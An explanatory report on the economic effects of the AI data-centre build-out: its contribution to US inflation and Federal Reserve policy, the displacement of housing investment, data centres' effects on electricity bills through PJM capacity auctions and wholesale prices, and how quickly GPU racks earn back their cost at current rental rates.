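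General inflation can follow if total spending exceeds what the economy can produce, because sellers of almost everything can then charge more. In *Navigating Economic Shocks*, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, explained this in July using the output gap, the difference between actual GDP and the GDP the economy can sustain with stable prices. A positive gap pushes inflation up (Jefferson, 2026).

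There are signs of such a gap. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that purchases by American consumers and private businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% after inflation in the third quarter, up from 4.6% in the second. New claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest since 1969. However, imports met part of this demand, which reduced the strain on American producers.

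A series of one-off price rises can also turn into general inflation if companies and workers start to expect it, because companies then raise prices in advance and workers ask for more pay. This is more likely now that tariffs, an oil shock and the chip shortage have come in quick succession than it would be after any one of them alone.

ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, thinks businesses increasingly believe their customers can handle price increases of about 3%. Core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over the latest three months. But workers have not obtained matching pay rises, and in September surveys and bond prices still pointed to stable long-term inflation expectations.

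Core inflation was 3.12% in September, while Goldman Sachs put the Dallas Fed's trimmed-mean measure, which leaves out the largest price rises and falls each month, at 2.27%. The difference supports the milder interpretation because it suggests that steep increases in a minority of products account for much of the excess. Waller's more recent three-month figure supports the opposite view. The case for general inflation currently rests much more on strong demand than on wages.

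### AI's part compared with oil and tariffs

The Fed's inflation target is based on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers nearly everything households consume. Fed staff attributed the rise in PCE inflation over the past year mostly to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and AI-related demand. The Fed's meeting minutes don't include estimates of how much each contributed.

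| Inflation over 12 months | Total PCE | Core PCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.7 points |
| June (staff estimate) | 3.7% | 3.3% | 0.4 points |
| August (staff estimate) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 0.4 points |
| August, by BEA's new method | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.4 points |
| September (staff estimate) | 3.6% | 3.1% | 0.5 points |

The September figures come from Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* (2026). BEA was due to change its method at the end of that month, which probably explains most of the apparent fall in core inflation since August.

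The last column is a rough guide to the direct effect of energy and food prices. It leaves out the indirect effect of oil prices, such as higher freight costs for furniture.

Core inflation in September was 1.1 percentage points above the 2% target. If AI contributed the half-point that economists forecast in July, it accounts for a little under half of the excess, and tariffs, indirect energy costs and other factors account for the remaining 0.6 points. This calculation is rough, because the forecast was for the end of the year and economists may have meant different things by the half-point, but it suggests that inflation would still be above target without the build-out.

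AI's share of inflation could grow as other causes fade. In July, several Fed officials thought companies had already passed on most of the earlier tariff increases.

### What Federal Reserve officials said

Federal Reserve officials became more worried about AI's effect on inflation during 2026. In June, most of them could imagine AI demand, the Middle East conflict or tariffs keeping inflation high, and almost all thought they would probably have to raise rates if that happened, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026).

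By July they disagreed about how widely AI was affecting prices. Several thought it had affected the prices of only a few kinds of product. Several others believed it was already raising prices more broadly by increasing total demand, or soon would. A few said it was too early to distinguish a change in relative prices from lasting inflation.

The Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a point in September, to a range of 3.75–4%. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026) reports that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, called this a "sober decision" and stressed that the economy was strengthening with the labour market at full employment. By mid-October officials were increasingly treating the AI boom as a lasting source of inflation, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026).

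Federal Reserve officials left rates unchanged on 28 October by ten votes to two. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point rise. The minutes, published on 18 November, show that many officials saw AI demand straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology. Several thought the pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*).

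Some Federal Reserve officials warned that the investment surge could push demand further ahead of supply if production capacity grew more slowly than expected. Most still expected inflation to fall eventually as the effects of tariffs, energy and AI eased, according to CFi.CN's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's minutes. Most officials noted that AI-related debt was growing quickly, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements. Fed staff warned that off-balance-sheet leases and AI companies' financing of one another could magnify losses if returns were disappointing.

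On 19 November Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, called inflation "borderline disturbingly high". CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026) reports that Goolsbee thought the AI boom might be helping to overheat the economy and indirectly raising the prices of services.

At a discussion in Brasília that day, Jefferson said that spending on data centres and computing equipment was adding to demand and inflation. The Fed has published no transcript, so these remarks come from EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), which cites Reuters. In a prepared speech six days earlier, he had said that AI could raise productive capacity "substantially but gradually".

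Warsh devoted a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November to productivity, jobs and what AI might mean for monetary policy.

The committee next meets on 8–9 December. Almost all officials said in October that further increases would probably be appropriate, and by mid-November traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise in December at about 95%. Waller wants officials to consider a half-point rise, but John Williams, president of the New York Fed, sees no need for such a large step.

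### Whether AI will lower inflation later

Some officials expect AI to reduce inflation eventually. If a company can do the same work in fewer hours, its costs fall, and competition should force it to lower its prices or at least raise them more slowly. Higher productivity across the economy also lets people and businesses spend more before shortages appear. According to Xinhua's *会议纪要显示美联储官员倾向进一步加息* (2026), some officials argued in October that AI was helping to expand output without tightening the labour market.

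Building data centres raises demand for servers and electricians now, but the productivity gains come only after other businesses have learned to use AI. Jefferson said in a July speech that the direction of inflation depends on which effect arrives sooner.

Suppose that AI investment and share-price gains raise demand by 1% of GDP immediately and keep it there, while AI raises what the economy can produce by 0.25% each year. Demand exceeds supply by 0.75% of GDP in the first year and by 0.5% in the second, and supply catches up in the fourth. Supply takes longer to catch up if people spend some of their expected income gains in advance.

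Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks AI will keep adding to inflation for another 12 to 24 months. Economists at Goldman Sachs, however, wrote in late October that the AI boom's strongest push to the economy was passing. Both could be right, because prices can keep rising for some time after spending stops accelerating. New chip factories could bring electronics prices down well before AI makes the rest of the economy more productive.

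AI also complicates the choice of interest rate because it may change the neutral rate, which is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy in the long run. If people expect AI to make the economy more productive, companies want to borrow more and households save less, so the neutral rate rises. A Fed rate of 2% after inflation restrains spending if the neutral rate is 1%, but not if AI has raised the neutral rate to 2%. Jefferson notes that AI could also lower the neutral rate by increasing inequality, because people with high incomes save more. Nobody can observe the neutral rate directly, so officials may learn only afterwards that their policy was too loose or too tight.

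### Housing and other investment

When nearly everyone who wants a job has one, a country can build more data centres only by importing more, finding extra workers or building less of something else. Importing servers displaces little domestic production, but the construction work competes with housebuilding for workers.

The build-out may raise housebuilders' bills for labour and steel, and it makes computers more expensive for ordinary businesses. Both also pay more to borrow if AI debt pushes up bond yields or the Fed raises rates. Xinhua reports that some officials at the Fed's October meeting worried that companies were investing too much in AI and crowding out other investment.

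Investment in computers appears to have displaced housing investment in the third quarter. Computer investment surged, while housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage had reached 7.32% by late October. David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, expects builders to start work on 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019.

Much of the weakness in housing began before the Fed raised rates in September, though. The homeownership rate has been slipping since 2022, and the July minutes already described mortgage activity as depressed. The September increase came two weeks before the quarter ended, too late to explain much of that quarter's fall in housing investment. Kelly adds that the 7.32% mortgage rate is slightly below the 50-year average of 7.68%, but what buyers can afford also depends on house prices.

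Bond yields rose 0.35 points between July and September. If the whole rise fed through to mortgages, a rough calculation suggests it would add about $95 to the monthly payment on a new 30-year loan of $400,000 at 7.32%, bringing the payment to roughly $2,750. If AI borrowing caused a quarter of the rise, which is a guess, it would account for about $24 of that payment. That might discourage a few buyers, but it is too small to explain the state of the housing market. Any part of the Fed's own rate increases that is due to AI would add to this effect.

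The evidence that AI has displaced ordinary business investment is weaker still. Investment in industrial equipment grew at an annual rate of 24.7% in the third quarter, though some of this equipment may itself be for data centres. In July banks reported easier lending standards for the fourth quarter in a row. Companies in general were paying very little more interest than the government, while the gap for hyperscalers was widening. If AI borrowing were leaving less money for other companies, their borrowing costs should have risen too.

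Small businesses are a possible exception. The July minutes describe credit as somewhat restrictive for them while large companies could borrow easily, but tight credit for small firms has many possible causes. Overall, displacement looks real for particular trades and materials. It is so far hard to find in total business investment, though further rate increases could change that.

### Why higher rates barely slow the builders

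Interest is a small part of the cost of a server. The owner of a $100 asset bears two main costs each year: the interest on the money tied up in it and the loss of its value. The table shows how a rise in interest rates from 7% to 7.5% changes these costs for a server that lasts five years and for a house that loses 1% of its value a year.

| First-year cost of a $100 asset | At 7% interest | At 7.5% interest | Increase |
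|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $7 + $20 = $27 | $7.50 + $20 = $27.50 | Just under 2% |
| House | $7 + $1 = $8 | $7.50 + $1 = $8.50 | Just over 6% |

A company that expects large profits from AI is unlikely to cancel an order because of a 2% difference. Kroszner doubts that a half-point rise in interest rates would slow AI investment much, because companies are so excited about it.

The Fed can still reduce total demand, but mostly by curbing spending outside the AI build-out. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argues that offsetting oil prices and AI demand would take "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates. These include households with mortgages, car loans and credit-card debt, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff. Many of them have gained little from the rise in share prices, and inflation is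 already eroding the incomes of poorer households.

The builders may become more sensitive to interest rates as they borrow more. In September investors were still demanding unusually high yields on hyperscaler bonds because companies were selling so many bonds with such long terms. Investment in data-centre buildings is also probably more sensitive to rates than investment in servers, because the buildings, like houses, last longer.

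Local opposition could slow construction sooner than higher interest rates do. Lichtenberg reports that measures restricting data centres passed in 44 places in November's midterm elections. If companies build less as a result, demand for chips and electricians will ease without a rise in mortgage rates.

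## How data centres affect electricity bills

A household electricity bill covers energy, the networks that carry it, and capacity, which means keeping enough power plants available for the hours of the year when demand is highest. New data centres usually raise the price of energy and capacity, but they can lower the price of networks by sharing the cost of wires that existing customers would otherwise pay for alone.

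These effects partly cancel out, so studies can disagree about whether data centres have raised bills. Up to 2024, the average American household probably paid little or nothing extra because of them. Since June 2025, many households in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest have paid noticeably more.

### Energy, capacity and networks

Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and in a wholesale market the last plant needed sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region has 60 megawatts (MW) of wind and nuclear power that costs almost nothing to run, 40 MW of efficient gas plants at $30 per megawatt-hour and 20 MW of old gas plants at $60. At a demand of 95 MW, the price is $30. A 10 MW data centre raises demand to 105 MW, the old plants start up, and the price doubles for everyone. Real markets have many more plants, so prices rise in smaller steps, but the steps get larger when supply is tight.

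A data centre that runs around the clock also adds almost its full load to the yearly peak in demand, so the region needs more generating capacity. Some regions buy capacity in auctions. Texas doesn't, and plant owners there rely on energy prices that can rise to $5,000 per megawatt-hour when power is scarce. Where a regulated company owns both the plants and the wires, it recovers the cost of new plants through the rates it charges customers.

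Networks work differently because most of their cost is fixed. For example, a network that costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). New data centres then use another 5 TWh.

| Extra network cost per year | Total cost | Cost per kWh over 25 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 4 cents |
| $250 million | $1.25 billion | 5 cents |
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | 6 cents |

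Existing customers gain if the new load adds less than $250 million a year to network costs, and lose if it adds more. This assumes the data centres pay the same 5 cents per kWh as everyone else. Large users often pay less, since they connect at high voltage and make little use of local wires. If they paid 3 cents, they would contribute only $150 million, and other customers would pay any extra network costs above that.

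### The capacity auctions in PJM

PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the highest concentration of data centres in the country. To buy capacity, PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant gets the same price, so even a small shortage can raise payments to all of them.

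PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) records a jump of $241 per megawatt-day in the capacity price at the July 2024 auction, which covered the year starting in June 2025. Plant closures and a stricter method of rating plants' reliability also contributed to the rise. After state governors objected to the cost, PJM and the federal regulator agreed on a price cap. All three auctions since then have ended at the cap, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

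| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion |

The shortage grew in the latest auction, in July 2026, even though the price fell slightly because the price cap was lower. PJM (2026) reported that supply was 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, compared with about 6,500 MW in the previous auction. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but so far most of the money has gone to existing ones.

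PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centres added $7.3 billion to the cost of the capacity auction for 2026/27, which would have been about $8.8 billion without them (Energy Central, *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices*). It put their effect on the latest auction at $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges over the last four auctions.

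Data centres buy capacity too, so other customers don't pay all of that. Much of the demand behind the estimates is a forecast. PJM buys capacity for a future year, so households can pay for a shortage caused by data centres that haven't been built yet.

### What the auctions do to a household bill

Take a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 MW, when the grid is at its peak.

- A rise of $241 per megawatt-day costs it 0.0025 × $241 = $0.60 a day.
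- Over a month of 30 days, that is about $18.

Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that average household bills would probably rise by $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio, so the simple calculation is close to expectations there. The effect could be much smaller elsewhere in PJM, because some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts and so avoid the auction price, at least for a while.

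At the latest price, the same household's capacity charge comes to about $24 a month. On the monitor's figures, data centres cause at most about $9 of this. (They raise both the price and the amount of capacity PJM buys, and only the higher price affects an existing household.)

Bills outside PJM have followed a different course. Nationally, average electricity rates rose by 5.2% a year between 2021 and 2024, slightly less than core consumer prices. Prices rose most in the Northeast and on the West Coast. California's average price went up by nearly 40%, largely because of wildfire costs. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* also lists Maine and Maryland among the states with sharp increases, while prices in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada fell after adjusting for inflation between 2019 and 2025. Maine has hardly any data centres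 and Iowa has many, so data centres clearly don't explain most of the differences between states.

### Evidence that wholesale prices have risen

Reid Taylor of the Dallas Fed and two co-authors made the most detailed estimate of how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices, in *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026). They modelled 23 regional US markets with and without data centres. In the model, the cheapest available plants meet demand in every hour, with limits on how much power can flow between regions. They estimate that by 2025, data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028.

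Energy makes up roughly half of the retail price of electricity, so a 6.9% rise in wholesale prices adds about 3.5% to a bill if companies pass it on in full. That is about $5 on a $150 monthly bill nationally. The same bill would rise by about $11 in northern Virginia, and the national increase would be about $9 by 2028.

Roughly half of the extra money that generators receive covers the cost of producing more power. Buyers pay the other half to plants that would have been running anyway. Regulated utilities may eventually return some of that second half to their customers, but plant owners in competitive markets can keep it.

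The estimates rely on weak data about how much power data centres use. Many operators publish the maximum power their sites can draw but not how much they use, and in Kay and colleagues' March version about a third of sites had not published even the maximum. The March version also held power flows between regions at their historical level and put the national price effect at only 2–6%. The October version is more realistic because it allows those flows to change, but the size of the revision suggests that 6.9% is approximate.

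In the March version, Texas had the second-most data-centre capacity, but data centres added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale price, compared with about $5 in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. Kay and colleagues think the effect was smaller in Texas because it has been building power supply faster than any other state.

The effect on general inflation is small. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) projects that higher electricity prices will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030.

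### Evidence that average prices have not

Studies of what customers actually pay suggest the opposite. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared price trends across states. It found that average prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use had increased than in the rest.

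That correlation doesn't prove that new demand lowers prices, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to get around this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a study from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies largely fund. They needed something that influences where data centres go but doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices, so they used the length of interstate highway that the federal government had planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways.

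States with more planned highway got more data centres, after allowing for population and economic output. Watten and colleagues then compared residential electricity prices from 2015 to 2024 and found that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered them by about 0.35%, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 1.2%.

They calculate that data centres cut rates for the average household by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they do so by applying their estimate for the whole decade to those years. Their separate estimate for 2019–2024 is half as large and gives a cut of less than 3%.

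The method also has weaknesses. Highway length is a fairly weak predictor of data-centre capacity, though Watten and colleagues use a statistical test designed for this problem. It is also related to a state's size and terrain, which might affect electricity costs directly. And when they compare changes from one year to the next, the estimated effect is zero. They interpret this to mean that the benefit takes time to appear, but it could also mean that there is little or no benefit. The study is good evidence that data centres did not raise average residential prices before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

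### How both can be true

Electricity bills cover wires and other fixed costs as well as wholesale energy. A data centre can push up the wholesale price, but it also pays towards the fixed costs, which leaves less for other customers to pay. That saving can outweigh the increase in the energy price.

Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and over 20% of Virginia's. The table gives a rough estimate of their effect on household bills by combining those shares with the wholesale price effects that Kay and colleagues estimate. It uses 20% for Virginia and applies their northern Virginia figure to the whole state. It assumes that a household would pay 15 cents per kWh without data centres, half for energy and half for fixed costs, and that data centres need no new network and pay the same share of fixed costs per kWh as everyone else.

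| Cents per kWh | Without data centres | United States | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Fixed costs | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Total | 15.0 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

The national price rises slightly and Virginia's falls, even though wholesale prices rise more in Virginia. But these results depend on generous assumptions, and Virginia's saving would disappear if serving the data centres raised its fixed costs by just over 6%. In practice, Virginia's rates have risen at about the average pace, which suggests that the two effects have roughly offset each other.

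The studies also measure effects over different time spans. Kay and colleagues remove the data centres from their model but leave the power plants in place, so they measure a short-run effect. Over a decade, utilities respond to higher demand by building new plants, which can be cheaper to run than the old ones. Watten and colleagues allow for this response. New demand lowers average prices in the long run if the full cost of serving it, including new plants, is below the current average cost.

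That condition is harder to meet now than it was in 2019. Gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, transformers are scarce, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. Watten and colleagues' data also end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers' bills. Spare power plants and power lines kept prices down in the earlier period, but much of PJM now has little spare capacity left.

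### What could happen in Texas

Texas has so far avoided large price effects, but the planned data centres would add much more demand. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced projects with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Existing demand in Texas ranges from about 35 to 85 GW in the weeks around the summer peak.

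In the main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, which adds $16.40 to the monthly bill of a home using 1,000 kWh a month. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from regulated charges for new transmission lines. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh across five years of weather data.

How much demand the grid can meet depends heavily on where data centres are built. With no new power plants or transmission lines, adding 5 GW of load near Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the season. Adding the same load at Childress, a small town in northern Texas, would leave more than 500 times as much unmet, because the lines there can't carry enough power.

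Many of the projects may never happen. The Texas grid operator has acknowledged that its long-term forecasts are "likely overstated", according to TechRadar's *The storm is here*. If companies build only three-quarters of the announced capacity, the wholesale part of the increase falls by about a third, from 1.12 to 0.76 cents.

### Making data centres pay

In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. The pledge doesn't set electricity rates, and state regulators still decide who pays for power lines. Wisconsin's regulator has ruled that those who benefit from new infrastructure must pay for it, and TechRadar reports that Florida and Pennsylvania have passed similar laws.

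Special tariffs for large users often include a minimum payment because a data centre may use less electricity than expected. In the earlier example of a network that costs $1 billion a year, suppose the utility spends an extra $250 million a year to serve a data centre that expects to use 5 TWh but ends up using only 2 TWh.

- With no minimum payment, the utility spreads $1.25 billion over 22 TWh, and everyone pays 5.7 cents per kWh instead of 5.
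- If the data centre must pay at least 85% of the $250 million it was due to contribute, the other customers pay 5.2 cents.

In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that such rules discourage speculative requests. This is useful because utilities build for the demand they expect, though it doesn't show how much households have saved. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued similar minimum bills or long-term contracts.

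Tariffs like these mainly protect customers from the cost of unused networks. They don't stop data centres' power use from raising the wholesale price. In Zhou and colleagues' main case, households would still face about two-thirds of the increase even if a tariff made data centres pay for every new transmission line. Badly designed rules can make the increase larger. If data centres paid no share of Texas transmission costs, it would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64.

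Data centres that supply their own power can limit the rise in wholesale prices more directly. When Zhou and colleagues allow new gas plants next to the data centres, the increase for households falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices are lower. But if the plants cost 25% more to build at those sites, it again becomes cheaper to build many of the transmission lines instead. A data centre that leaves the grid completely would pay nothing towards the grid's fixed costs.

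PJM is trying to add supply and limit demand. Under its "Connect and Manage" proposal, large data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to operate flexibly when the grid is short of power. It also planned a "backstop" purchase of power from additional plants, initially 6,800 MW. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that PJM thought the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

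In September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). On that estimate, nine-tenths of the planned purchase would have been for demand that utilities no longer expect.

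State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to delay its next regular auction, due in December, until it takes data centres out of its demand forecast. They warn that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026). They have a good case, given how much the forecasts have changed in a few months. But if PJM leaves data centres out, it would have too little capacity for everyone unless those that do get built bring their own power or accept cuts at peak times.

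### Local votes

Some communities do not want data centres at all, so 44 places voted for restrictions in November's midterm elections. Roughly 70% of Americans say they oppose having one built near them. Electricity bills are a common complaint, along with noise, air pollution, water use and the tax exemptions that many states offer.

A local ban on data centres can spare a town the noise and perhaps the cost of a new substation, but it does little to limit the town's electricity bills if the company builds elsewhere on the same grid. Kay and colleagues find that trade in electricity spreads the price effects to regions with few data centres. In PJM, a town that turns down a data centre can still pay a higher capacity price if a neighbouring county accepts it. Local restrictions would lower bills across the grid only if they reduced or delayed total construction. A ban might even raise local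 bills if the town has spare network capacity that the data centre would have helped to pay for.

### Ireland

Ireland has gone further than any US state in making data centres supply their own power. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to its Central Statistics Office. Virginia's share is about the same, but Ireland has a small island grid with limited connections to its neighbours. In the early 2020s, the grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, where most of them are, because it feared power shortages.

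Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in the European Union. Ireland's reliance on imported gas and its scattered population explain much of this, and nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much data centres add. Until 2022, Irish network charges were also designed to shift some costs from large business users to households, so households benefited less than they could have from sharing fixed costs.

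In December 2025 the Irish regulator set new conditions for large data centres that want to connect to the grid. They must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand, and make it available to the wholesale market. This should limit their effect on capacity and peak prices, provided this supply is running when the grid needs it. Few data centres can have been built under these rules yet, so there is no evidence of how the rules affect household bills.

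## Whether data centres earn back their cost

An AI data centre pays off if its owner recovers the cost of its chips before they become obsolete. At the rents of late 2026, an owner who keeps the chips busy can do so in about a year. But many of the chips that companies have ordered won't arrive until 2027 or later, when rents may be much lower.

### The cost and rent of one rack

Carpinelli and colleagues work out the payback period for one rack, a cabinet of servers, of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 type. It holds 72 GPUs and takes up less than a square metre of floor. With its share of the surrounding data centre, it costs about $4.5 million:

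| Part | Cost per rack |
|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million |
| Cooling and ventilation | $0.38 million |
| Building | $0.24 million |
| Land | $0.12 million |
| Other | $0.24 million |

Running the rack costs another $190,000 a year, more than half of it for electricity. In October 2025, Amazon and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips, charged about $760 an hour for a rack like this, and Oracle charged $1,152. A customer renting one all year would have paid between $6.6 million and $10.1 million.

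The payback period is the installed cost divided by the yearly rent after running costs:

- At the lowest rent: $4.5 million ÷ ($6.6 million − $0.19 million) = 0.70 years, or about eight months.
- At the highest rent: $4.5 million ÷ ($10.1 million − $0.19 million) = 0.45 years, or between five and six months.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a data centre earns back its cost in about one year. This figure leaves some room for things they couldn't measure, such as company overheads, rental-management software, idle hours, broken chips and discounts on long contracts. Extra charges for storage and networking add to the owner's income. The estimate leaves out interest, the months between paying for a data centre and opening it, and any power plant the owner has to build.

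They doubt that the factors they list would change the result radically, but discounts and idle time easily could. If customers pay half the list price and use the rack 60% of the time, the lowest rent falls to $6.6 million × 0.5 × 0.6 = $1.98 million a year. The rack then pays for itself in $4.5 million ÷ ($1.98 million − $0.19 million), or about two and a half years.

Interest lengthens the payback period further. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on 96% of its debt, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Investors buying the bonds that fund its next data centres want 15–16%. On $4.5 million, the first year's interest is $315,000 at 7% and $675,000 at 15%. Either amount is more than the rack costs to run. Payback then takes almost three years at 7% and more than three at 15%, instead of two and a half.

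Falling rents would reduce returns more. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows that rents for Nvidia's older H100 chip fell by roughly 30% a year between late 2023 and early 2026. If the $1.98 million rent fell at that pace, the rack would take almost five years to earn back its $4.5 million cost, ignoring interest. With 7% interest, it would never earn back the full amount, although the owner would still have the land, the building and its power and cooling systems, which make up about a third of the cost. By contrast, a rack that earns $6.6 million in its first year would pay for itself before rents fell much.

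### Rents in late 2026

The list prices of October 2025 work out at $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour. In September 2026, the cheapest GB200 offer on GPUTable's price tracker, *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, was $6.22. The B200, a chip of the same "Blackwell" generation in a different kind of server, rented for $8.92 in early December on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing. Three months earlier it had rented for $6.38, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report from 中财网. The report puts the payback period for cloud companies at about nine months.

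SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, was asking $10–12 for small clusters of Blackwell chips in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much.

Applied to the same $4.5 million rack, these rents give the following payback periods before interest:

| Rent per GPU-hour | Rack always in use | Rack in use 60% of the time |
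|---|---|---|
| $10.50 (lowest list price, October 2025) | 8 months | 14 months |
| $6.22 (cheapest GB200 offer, September 2026) | 14 months | 25 months |
| $8.92 (B200, December 2026) | 10 months | 17 months |
| $10–12 (SpaceX, November 2026) | 7–9 months | 12–15 months |

Server prices have risen since 2025. If the rack itself now costs 20% more, all of these periods are about 13% longer. Even so, the one-year estimate has remained fairly accurate for owners who can keep their chips rented.

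The market started to cool in November. SpaceX's new prices were 20–35% below the $15–15.50 it had previously charged small customers. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53. On Ornn, rents for the newer B300 fell by 24% from mid-October, and rents for the B200 fell by about 9% from early November.

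Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average GPU rental price was rising. He said prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and small separate clusters are a poor substitute.

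There are other signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suspect that some start-ups committed to more servers than they can use.

JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. A new US rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres may also send more of those chips to the United States.

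Prices for longer contracts suggest that customers expect rents to fall. In the six months to November, the spot price of renting an Nvidia B200 chip rose by 28%, compared with 22% for a one-year contract and 14% for a two-year contract, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data cited in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item. So far this looks more like the end of an acute shortage than a glut, since B200 rents in early December were still about 40% higher than three months before.

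### How long the chips stay useful

Companies choose the number of years over which they spread a server's cost in their accounts, and the choice changes their reported profits. Alphabet generally uses six years, so a $3 million rack costs it $500,000 a year in depreciation, compared with $1 million over three years. The longer life adds $500,000 to reported profit in each of the first three years without bringing in more cash.

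If the rack is worthless after three years, the company has to write off the remaining $1.5 million. A company that keeps buying more racks can hide the problem for some time, because the flattering figures for new racks outweigh the write-offs on old ones. (Tax deductions follow separate rules.)

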